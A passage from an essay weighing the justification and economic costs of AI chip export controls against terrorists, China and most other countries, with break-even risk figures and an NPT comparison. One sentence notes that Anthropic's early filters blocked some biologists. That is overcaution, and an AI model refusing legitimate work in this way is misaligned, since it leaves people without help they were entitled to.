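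The reduction in risk must also be net of any risk the restriction adds. A chip ban may make an accident less likely but war more likely if the excluded state feels threatened, or it may push users towards models that nobody monitors. If spending the same $4.4 billion a year on resilience would reduce the risk further, a government should do that instead, even if the restriction would break even.

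### Terrorists, one rival and most of the world

Restrictions aimed at terrorists are the easiest to justify, but chip controls are only a small part of what is needed. A group that wants help with a pathogen could run a finished model on a modest number of chips, so protecting model weights and filtering public models matter more. These measures can also block legitimate users, as Anthropic's first filters did with some biologists. Restrictions on small pariah states, which Hendrycks and his co-authors group with terrorists, are harder to justify because they also affect civilians. Suppliers could reduce the harm to those civilians by offering narrow applications, such as software that reads X-rays.

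A restriction aimed at one rival affects far more people, and in China's case the loss may be lasting. China's economy is about $20 trillion, so on the same assumptions an eight-month delay would cost it $88 billion a year. Permanently losing a fifth of AI's contribution to growth would cost it about $260 billion a year by the tenth year. To break even, the restriction would have to cut the yearly probability of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 0.88 percentage points in the first case and 2.6 in the second. A war between great powers could do much more than $10 trillion of harm, which would lower the reduction needed, but a restriction might also make such a war more likely.

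The purpose of the restriction matters as much as the burden it imposes. If chip controls slowed a reckless training project, people in China would be safer too. If the controls are meant to preserve an American military lead, they are meant to leave China less secure, and the United States has to justify them as self-defence. Self-defence can be a good reason, but it requires evidence of a particular threat and controls limited to that threat. It would not satisfy the impartial observer whom Nye had in mind. The United States would have a stronger case to that observer if it accepted the same limits on dangerous training runs that it wanted China to accept.

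Limits that apply to most countries are the hardest to justify. The NPT also restricts most countries, but it denies them a weapon that few of them wanted, and nearly all of them agreed to it. A national chip quota denies countries something they want, usually because of what someone else might do. Few of the countries that the AI Diffusion Rule would have capped had threatened anyone, and a major concern was that their chips might end up in China. A supplier could address that concern directly with milder measures, such as location checks and inspections of large data centres, and let countries that accept them buy as many chips as they can use.
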